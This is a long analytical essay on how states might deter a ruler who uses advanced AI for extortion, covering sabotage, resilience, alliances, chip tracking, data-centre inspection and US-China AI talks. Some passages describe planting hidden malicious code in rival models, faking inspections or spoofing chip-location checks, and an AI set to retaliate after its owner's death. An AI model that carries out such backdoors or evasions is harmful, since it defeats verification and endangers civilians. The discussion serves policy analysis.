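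Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence, and attacks. In another, American spies miss a new type of model, and China gains an insurmountable lead.

Even good spies would raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are such bids, and spies identify 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless projects. They will miss five real bids and raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two thirds of their alarms will be wrong.

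Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency proposals would reduce the danger. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks rivals would take no action if nobody had proposed MAIM, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work. A ruler planning extortion would have strong reasons to refuse inspections, and his refusal would prove little, because many governments keep their AI projects secret for ordinary military reasons.

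A related dispute concerns where to draw the line. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone had time to respond. They answer that in most projections this takes months to years, and that states could use the same monitoring to enforce an earlier limit.

An earlier limit might be hard to define. Delaney describes how a leader could add computing power and automate research gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. The growing use of AI to build AI fits this pattern. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on essential services could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. A vague limit might keep a cautious government well back,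 but this ruler might take it as a sign that nobody was prepared to enforce it.

### Whether sabotage would stop him or only delay him

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, three researchers at RAND, argued that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone from pursuing superintelligence, because a government would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival disable it. Abecassis similarly thought that the losses from an attack would be too small to deter a determined rival.

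Even sabotage that usually works can damage a ruler's AI programme again and again without persuading him to end it. Suppose he values success at 100, has a 20 per cent chance of finishing before saboteurs stop him, and loses equipment worth 10 if they do. His expected gain from carrying on is 12 (20 per cent of 100, minus 80 per cent of 10), whereas stopping gains him nothing. On these figures, he would give up only if his chance of finishing fell below about 9 per cent.

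Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM might not prevent superintelligence, but argue that it would still be useful. A ruler who carried on would have to spend money and time protecting his project. His refusal to negotiate would also show other governments what he intended, and they could then consider stronger action.

A delay may be enough to prevent extortion. If the ruler's AI is only three months ahead of his victims', sabotage that sets him back six months removes his lead, provided they keep working and he doesn't damage their projects in return. Mueller notes that a state with AGI might attack its competitors to preserve its advantage, so the victims would need to protect their own AI while sabotaging his.

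Saboteurs might also gain time by making the ruler distrust his AI. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into American models, or merely claim that it had. A ruler who suspected a fault would hesitate to use the AI against a nuclear power. He would have to search the model for it, possibly with engineers he distrusted. But a real fault might make the AI attack a country he had meant to spare, harming the people the saboteurs were trying to protect.

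### Bombing the programme

States have attacked other countries' nuclear programmes several times. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad. Iraq responded with a larger secret programme, whose full extent inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War. The Stuxnet computer virus later wrecked roughly a thousand machines at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and Iran replaced them. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

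None of these targets had nuclear weapons, so the precedents are weak support for bombing a nuclear power's data centres. The precedents also show that attacks can push a programme into hiding. An AI programme is harder to hide while it needs huge data centres, but engineers can copy the finished model to another country before an attack. The ruler could then resume the programme wherever he had enough chips.

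Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons. Each would also watch the other with an "intensity verging on paranoia", and a misunderstanding could start a war. A smaller country with a single large data centre would be much easier to disarm, but it is also less likely to have AI that could threaten the world.

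Hendrycks and Khoja argue that trying to dominate every other country should count as an act of war, and that sabotaging the attempt would be self-defence. They expect governments to accept this view as they grasp the danger, just as they came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have seemed absurd in 1930. Countries that agreed might find it easier to justify an attack, but the ruler might still see them as the aggressors and retaliate.

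Fear of falling behind would influence a government's decision to attack. In "Two Moonshots", a crisis exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants considered what the United States should do if China might reach AGI first. How much they thought the first country would gain affected how seriously they considered measures that could destabilise relations with China. A government facing this ruler might start an unnecessary war because it overestimated his AI, or dismiss a real danger because it underestimated it.

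### Threatening retaliation

Once the ruler has a working AI weapon, other states can threaten to punish him for using it. Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a nuclear power can answer any kind of coercion over an important enough issue by raising the risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. On this view, a nuclear power would not be helpless against an AI that found new ways to hurt its population.

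A country without nuclear weapons might retaliate with cyberattacks on the ruler's data centres, with long-range drones, or by cutting off supplies he needs. Mueller doubts that tit-for-tat retaliation would be enough. A state that is losing the AI race might accept damage to its own AI if its rival lost something more valuable. Similarly, a ruler who can black out ten cities for every one his victim can reach might accept that exchange. The victim has to threaten something the ruler cares about losing, and he may care about few of the losses that would trouble another leader.

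Governments can make such threats more believable by saying exactly what would trigger them. But Mueller warns that the ruler could then safely do anything just short of the trigger. If allies promised to respond to any blackout that killed people, the ruler might cut the power to factories and leave the hospitals running. American and Russian leaders have also failed to carry out several explicit threats in the past decade.

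### Riding it out

The remaining options do not require the ruler to change his mind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whichever country develops it first. The United States would do this mainly by making its AI industry harder to disable and by developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They say the strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

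The approach draws on measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Mazarr, who proposes a similar strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, explains that nuclear deterrence became stable because second-strike capabilities left neither side much to gain by striking first. MAIM, by contrast, would make a first strike on AI projects an accepted policy. Under Mazarr's strategy, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, continue developing their own, and prepare their societies to keep functioning after an attack.

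Preparation would include manual controls, spare parts, offline backups and emergency power for hospitals. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which participants also gave priority to stronger infrastructure. They also wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks and a detailed response plan, all before a crisis began. Their recommendations are informed opinion, because the exercise simulated an emergency and did not test whether these measures would help.

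A modest improvement in resilience can change a government's answer to an ultimatum. In the first section's example, the threatened harm was 100, and the target conceded because the left side of the inequality was 15 and the right side was 13. If backups reduced the harm to 80, the left side would fall to 12 and the target would refuse, even though the ruler's threat was just as believable. The same improvement would help less if even a fifth of the threatened harm would be unbearable.

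Defences can also deter, by convincing the ruler that an attack would fail. Mueller points out that this works only if the ruler loses something by trying. If an AI can attempt a thousand intrusions and he loses almost nothing, he may as well try them all, however poor his chances. The defenders could give him more to lose by making each attempt reveal how his AI works and by punishing the attempts they catch.

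The drawbacks are the expense and the number of things that need protection. A country has to pay for its defences before it knows whether anyone will attack, and the ruler can look for whatever is left unprotected. An unsigned blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), doubts RAND's description of Rideout as relatively cheap. The reviewer says the plan includes a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, and fears that new bureaucracies would be slow. The reviewer's more serious objection is that nobody could ride out an AI that kept improving itself faster than defenders could adapt.

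Frelinger and Mueller's strategy and MAIM therefore rest on different beliefs about how AI will develop.

| Question | What MAIM needs to be true | What Rideout needs to be true |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does AI improve? | Slowly enough for rivals to notice a bid for dominance and stop it | Slowly enough for defenders to counter each new weapon |
| How much can rivals see? | How close a project is to dangerous AI | What new weapons a rival is likely to use |
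| How vulnerable are AI projects? | Vulnerable enough for sabotage to set them back | Robust enough to survive an attack |
| How large is the leader's advantage? | Potentially decisive, so that sabotage is worth the risk | Limited enough for others to survive it |
| How must the leader behave? | He must prefer stopping to a growing conflict, unless sabotage alone can stop him | He need not cooperate, but his attacks must leave enough intact to recover |

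Mazarr thinks the second column is closer to reality. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no country suddenly gains an advantage in everything. Rivals would then have years to adapt and little reason to bomb anyone, but if he is wrong, resilience might only postpone defeat.

Governments could combine parts of both strategies, but the two conflict over AI projects. MAIM requires those projects to remain exposed to sabotage, while Rideout would protect them. Countries can protect water systems and hospitals against the ruler whichever strategy they choose for data centres.

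### Refusing together

A group of states could agree in advance that none of them will give in to AI-backed extortion. This would reduce what the ruler could gain by threatening any one of them. Governments and companies could also promise to help any member he attacked. In March 2022, for example, three weeks after the Russian invasion, European operators connected Ukraine's grid to the continental network, which allowed neighbouring countries to supply it with power.

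Sharing electricity, spare parts and repair crews makes a small alliance more useful. In the simplified example from the previous section, resistance caused total losses of 60, each state gained 10 if the ruler failed, and resistance was worthwhile only if at least seven states joined. If sharing halved the losses, four states would be enough.

The agreement also has to penalize members for giving in, because each government would like the others to resist while it quietly makes a deal. Members could agree to disclose every demand they received and to withhold aid from anyone who gave in secretly. In the first section's example, a penalty of 5 would increase the target's loss from 13 to 18 if it conceded, so it would refuse even without better backups. But a country whose people were freezing might concede anyway, and its allies might be ashamed to impose the penalty.

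The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, is a partial model. If another country puts economic pressure on a member, the EU can respond with tariffs and other restrictions, but only after a large majority of member states agrees that coercion is taking place. Under such a rule, the ruler could block a decision by offering favourable terms to enough governments. A pact against an ultimatum with a ten-day deadline would have to provide at least some of its aid automatically.

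### Which threats would still reach this ruler

The effect of each option depends on whether the ruler cares about his people's losses, whether he fears for his own life, and whether his AI would carry on after his death.

| Option | Indifferent to his people's losses | Afraid for his own survival | AI that acts after his death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips and protect models | Limits him whatever he values | Limits him, but may make him act early if he relies on AI to stay in power | Helps if it comes before he has a usable AI |
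| Sabotage or bomb the programme | Takes away power that he does value | May look like the start of a plan to remove him | May set off the AI |
| Threaten retaliation | Reaches him only through his power or his life | Reaches him, if he believes stopping will save him | Reaches him while he lives, but not the AI |
| Harden and back up services | Reduces the harm he can threaten | Does the same with little risk of provoking him | Still reduces the harm |
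| Refuse demands together | Denies him what he wants | May make him look weak to his own generals | Can discourage him in advance, but not stop the AI |

A ruler who is indifferent to his people's suffering may still care about his army, his police and the data centres that keep him in power. Threatening these would be more likely to influence him than threatening his cities, and carrying out the threat would do less harm to people who had no say in his decisions. The United States took a similar view of Soviet leaders in 1980, when President Carter signed a directive that gave more weight to attacking their military forces and means of control. If the ruler valued nothing except his cause, other states would have to rely on making his attacks fail.

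A ruler's fear for his own life gives other states more influence over him, as long as he thinks he can save himself by stopping. In January 1991, US Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that if it used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would seek to remove its government. Saddam Hussein had chemical weapons and did not use them in that war. Other considerations may have restrained him, but the warning left him a way to survive. If the coalition had already been marching on Baghdad to depose him, the same threat would have given him no reason to hold back.

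Deterrence could provoke the ruler if he took it for an attempt to overthrow him. If he believes that rivals will soon disable his AI and that his own generals will then depose him, he may use it at once rather than wait and lose both the AI and his position. Sabotage is especially risky because he can't tell whether it is meant to delay his programme, prepare for an invasion or help a coup. The saboteurs could reduce this danger by telling him privately what they would tolerate and leaving his regime alone if he complied, but they would have to accept that a ruthless ruler might stay in power.

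An AI that could act after a ruler's death would protect him from assassination much as a second-strike capability protects a state from attack. Killing him would no longer end the danger and might trigger the threatened attack. A cyberattack that cut his communications might also trigger it if he had told the AI to treat a long silence as evidence of his death. Rivals would have to disable every copy that could act, and the weapons those copies controlled, before the AI detected the attempt.

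If a ruler had set an AI to retaliate after his death, other governments could promise his engineers and officers safety if they cut its power or revoked its access to weapons. Once he was dead, they would have little to gain from carrying out his revenge. The offer would have to reach them beforehand, since they might have only minutes to act on it. It would fail if the ruler had left nobody able to stop the AI, but he would have a reason to avoid that, because a fault such as a broken cable could trigger the attack while he was still alive.

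## What could be verified about a ruler's AI

If a ruler promised to limit his AI, other governments would want to check that he was keeping his promise. Their longest experience of such checks is with nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly using the material to build them.

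### How nuclear verification works

A country under IAEA safeguards declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and inspectors check the declaration. If a plant began the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, received 200 and shipped 300, they expect to find 400, within a small measurement error. Sealed cameras record what happens between visits. Inspectors also study satellite images and wipe surfaces for traces of material, because a few particles can reveal undeclared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this combination of methods as a common reference point for people designing AI agreements.

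All verification depends on a government signing the agreement and letting inspectors in. The government can later expel them, as North Korea did in December 2002.

South Africa shows what inspectors can establish when a government wants them to succeed. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993, and his government gave the IAEA wide access to its sites and records. Inspectors compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium South Africa still had, and judged the two consistent.

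Inspections can miss a secret weapons program, as they did in Iraq. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear plants and found the declared material in place, while Iraq worked on a bomb in buildings they did not visit, some of them on the same site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) attributes this partly to the IAEA's reliance on routine checks of individual plants. The agency now also considers other information about a country's nuclear abilities. A ruler planning extortion would behave more like Iraq than like South Africa, which cooperated with inspectors after giving up its weapons.

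### What an AI agreement would count

Inspectors can keep accounts of uranium because it is hard to produce and impossible to copy. They can't do the same with a model's weights, because a ruler could delete a model in front of them and keep a hidden copy on a few disks.

Most proposals therefore count chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking or enforcing AI agreements, and divides the problem into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure supervised chips aren't used for anything forbidden.

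However, inspectors can infer less about an owner's intentions from a chip than from uranium. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent has few civilian uses, whereas the same AI chip can be used to design a medicine or plan a cyberattack. Many agreements would therefore limit the amount of computing used to train a model. Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a specific limit, but their limits differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

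Governments would have to keep lowering any limit on the computing used to train a model, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year, so the IAEA does not face this problem. A limit on training would also miss a ruler who stole or downloaded a finished model, because he would need chips only to run it.

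### Tracking chips and checking where they are

A chip registry would record every advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, starting at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track all new production because so few companies make these chips and their essential parts. They propose halting production at any factory that refuses to cooperate. They consider a secret factory for leading chips infeasible today because of the size and complexity it would need.

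No complete registry of chips exists. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, could set one up for exported chips. They think all the methods in their paper could be achieved within about a year. A state could cheat by forging documents, selling chips through shell companies, or moving a serial number from one chip to another.

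A trusted server can check where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer in its place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip in Singapore should answer a server in the same city within a few milliseconds, but if smugglers had moved it to Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

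Researchers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and Nvidia says it is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald report estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In March 2026 a US House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check.

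A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by slowing its replies, but he can't make them travel faster than light. He might still use an unusually fast private line to deceive a distant server that estimates location from ordinary network speeds. He could also take control of the server. The method can't track unplugged chips, so it would miss a theft from a warehouse.

Location checks would help prevent chips from being smuggled to the ruler. They would do less about chips he already owned legally, since the chips' replies would only confirm that they were in his country. At best, the checks could show that chips were still in the data centre he had declared, and a chip that stopped replying would give inspectors a reason to visit.

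Avellar and Grunewald also propose a test that needs no network. Officials would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip from another country. But a ruler could easily bring one from a hidden site in his own country within two days, so the test is better suited to detecting smuggled chips than chips a ruler uses secretly at home.

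### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors inside a data centre can compare serial numbers with the declaration and check that the machines work. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, these inspections could start now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The survey also mentions a much stricter standard, with visits at short notice, laboratory tests that destroy sample chips, and monitoring designed to detect active deception. The researchers who defined this standard say it isn't feasible yet.

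In a 2026 American indictment, prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. To hide the missing equipment from inspectors, the men allegedly filled a site with non-working replicas carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. During an inspection, one of them allegedly pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should verify the identity of everyone they meet, look for tampered labels, and test whether the machines run.

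Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, particularly for a ruler whose AI can generate a convincing picture of a server room. An inspector can make this harder by telling staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code made up on the spot. Fixed cameras can also film one another, and laser scanners around the equipment can detect movement independently of the video, so the ruler would have to fake data from several systems at once.

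### How far a random check can go

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a ruler declares one million chips and 1 per cent of them are missing. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99 per cent chance of being present, so the chance that 300 are all present is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Inspectors who check 300 chips therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing.

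| Share of declared chips missing | Chips checked | Chance of finding at least one gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

The total number of chips in the country hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. But the ruler must not be able to influence which chips are sampled or move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors.

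A gap doesn't prove cheating either, because chips fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. If an honest government threw away that share and forgot to update its records, a check of 300 chips would find a gap about 74 per cent of the time. Inspectors would need to see the broken chips, or reliable records of their destruction.

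The same check cannot detect chips the ruler never declared. Even if inspectors checked all one million declared chips instead of a sample of 300, and found every one in its place, they would not learn about another 100,000 in a hidden data centre. Iraq deceived the IAEA in the same way, by leaving nuclear activities out of its declarations.

Factory records could expose undeclared chips. If chip makers had delivered 1.1 million chips to the ruler's country and he declared only one million, he would have to explain the other 100,000. But good records don't exist for all the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. The other 4.5 million belong to Chinese owners, smaller companies and owners nobody has identified. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators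 could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

### Finding hidden data centres

Governments can search for undeclared chips by looking for the buildings that house them, whether to inspect those buildings or, as under MAIM, to sabotage them. A data centre's most distinctive feature in a satellite image is its cooling equipment, and small data centres need much less of it. The table, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, gives data centre size in H100 chips.

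| Size | Power | Typical cooling | Can outsiders recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, rare on so small a building | Usually, if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 chips | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | With difficulty |
| 100 chips | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning equipment beside a 12-metre container | Almost never |

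The 10-megawatt boundary comes from a test of an image-recognition program by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which detected every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Electricity records could supplement the images, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines. The records also come from power companies, which a ruler could order to hand over false data. He could also hide a data centre's power use by building it inside an existing factory or giving it its own generators. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with deliberate concealment, nobody could rule out a hidden site with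 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

How quickly a hidden site could reach an agreement's training limit depends on the limit and the number of chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach the limit of 10²⁵ operations in one of the proposals in about a month. They would need almost eight years to reach the loosest limit, 10²⁷, but 100,000 chips could do it in less than ten months.

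### Proving what a chip computed

Inspectors who know where every chip is still have to find out what the chips are doing. One approach is to make the data centre keep evidence of its work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's machines and the outside world. A device on that link would calculate a short code, called a fingerprint, from all the data that passed through. If the operator later altered the data, it would no longer match the fingerprint.

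Inspectors would need other methods to interpret the fingerprints. They could ask the operator for the data and program behind a randomly chosen piece of work, rerun the work on a machine they trusted, and compare the results. If the operator had falsely described 5 per cent of the pieces, 60 such tests would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one false description. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers this partial rerunning as well as network monitoring, certificates produced by the chips, and sensors that measure power use from outside.

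These methods are less developed than inspections. Patell and Guest report that one version, in which hardware enforces limits on what a chip may do, could take several years to develop. A state might tamper with the chips, carry data on a disk past the monitoring device, or do the forbidden work at an undeclared site. The fingerprinting proposal does not cover undeclared sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could also guide evaders.

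Proof of what a chip computed may also not show what the computation was for. An AI that searches a power company's software for flaws does much the same work whether its owner plans to repair or exploit them. To prove that his military was doing nothing forbidden, the ruler would have to let foreigners examine its most secret work.

A simpler but harsher alternative is to cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every known chip is in a supervised building, the supervisors can do this whenever they are unsure what is going on. No complicated proof is then needed, because a chip without power can't compute anything. But a ruler who agreed to this would be letting foreigners turn off his AI.

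### People who know

Engineers, builders and officials may reveal what instruments miss. Hussein Kamel, who had directed Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents and admitted much more about its biological weapons. A whistleblower in an AI programme could similarly tell inspectors where a hidden data centre was, or what the ruler had asked his AI to do.

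Governments could begin protecting and rewarding whistleblowers without any new technology. Inspectors could also interview staff and notice when leading researchers stop publishing or disappear from their usual jobs. But witnesses can be mistaken, or lie for money, so inspectors would need to check their stories against other evidence.

The ruler could threaten his employees' families and keep each team from knowing what the others were doing. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 and was killed within days. Small data centres tend to be the hardest to see from space, and they also have fewer potential witnesses because they employ fewer people. If AI took over the engineers' work, the number of potential witnesses would fall further.

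### Verifying restraint

Suppose the ruler openly keeps his powerful AI and promises never to use it against anyone. Patell and Guest explain that other countries would find such a promise extremely hard to verify, because those countries would have to be confident both that the AI systems they knew about could not or would not attack them and that no others existed.

If a known model passed a test, that would provide limited reassurance, because its owner could retrain it afterwards. A model that refuses to plan attacks might still help build a successor that would plan them, or invent a new material or machine that the army later turns into a weapon. Inspectors also can't check in advance whether a promise about the future will be kept.

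Patell and Guest therefore look for ways the United States could ensure that breaking such a promise would bring heavy losses. In their simplest model, a government that wants to dominate others keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance. Gestures that require sacrifice do not help if the sacrifice is the same whether or not the government keeps its word, because an aggressive government would gladly make them to gain time.

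One of the more concrete proposals is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable as security. A government could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If the government broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. The government could leave the chips there indefinitely because it could still use them as normal.

It is hard to say how large a deposit of chips would be enough. If a ruler valued dominance at 100, he would have to lose at least that much by breaking his promise. If he had an even chance of recovering the chips by force, they would have to be worth at least 200 to him. The value of dominance might grow as his AI improved, so a deposit that was large enough at first might later be too small.

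The "active shield" is a weapon designed to fire only after an enemy has attacked. Other countries would have to check that its owner couldn't remove the restriction and had no ordinary weapons that could do the same job. The owner might also trigger the weapon by faking an attack. A simpler restriction, such as making a missile shut down outside a certain area, would be easier to verify because it depends only on the missile's location.

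A government could also arrange for its own assets to be locked or damaged if it struck first, for instance through a switch that cut the power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which allowed UN sanctions to return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later, but Russia and China rejected the result. So an automatic penalty may still depend on whether other governments enforce it.

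Patell and Guest acknowledge that all three mechanisms are speculative, and doubt that the United States would currently accept such limits on its sovereignty. The steps they consider more practical include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that defines how a model should behave, and giving Congress more control over the use of force, but a personalist ruler could quickly undo either of these.

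Restraint in their sense also means not threatening another country's survival. A ruler could keep that promise and still extort a border province.

An extortionist has some reason to use escrow, because he wants his victims to believe that he will spare them if they comply. He could place chips in a neutral country, which would destroy the chips if he attacked a government that had complied. The agreement would have to exempt attacks on governments that had refused, because penalising those would weaken his threat. The host would therefore have to judge whether a government he attacked had complied. Few neutral countries would want to administer an extortion agreement, or to house the ruler's chips while he was threatening their neighbours.

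### What the United States and China have agreed

As of late 2026, no agreement in force lets the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, inspect each other's AI. After President Trump received Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the American one uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

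US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims more fully in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but said both countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China objected, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

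Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which is a narrower commitment. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control.

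Neither the US nor China has explained what would count as a major action, how much a person would have to do, or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer who approves a thousand AI-selected targets with one click is formally involved in the decision. Inspectors would struggle to distinguish his approval from careful judgement, even if both countries let them in.

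The pledge might reduce the danger of a machine starting a war by itself. It builds on a 2024 agreement between the two countries that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it would not restrain the ruler in this scenario, because he is a person and would be giving the orders.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) pointed out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September agreement has no means of verification or enforcement and would not slow AI development or change the balance of AI power. She regards the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid escalating by accident. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a badly designed test, the channel would let Washington explain before Beijing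 responded, but a ruler who had ordered the break-in could also use it to lie.

The Shenzhen meeting brought no breakthrough. In its account of the meeting, China promised closer cooperation on AI and a plan for stabilising relations between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. He also told them that "whoever wins SI wins". The two leaders were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
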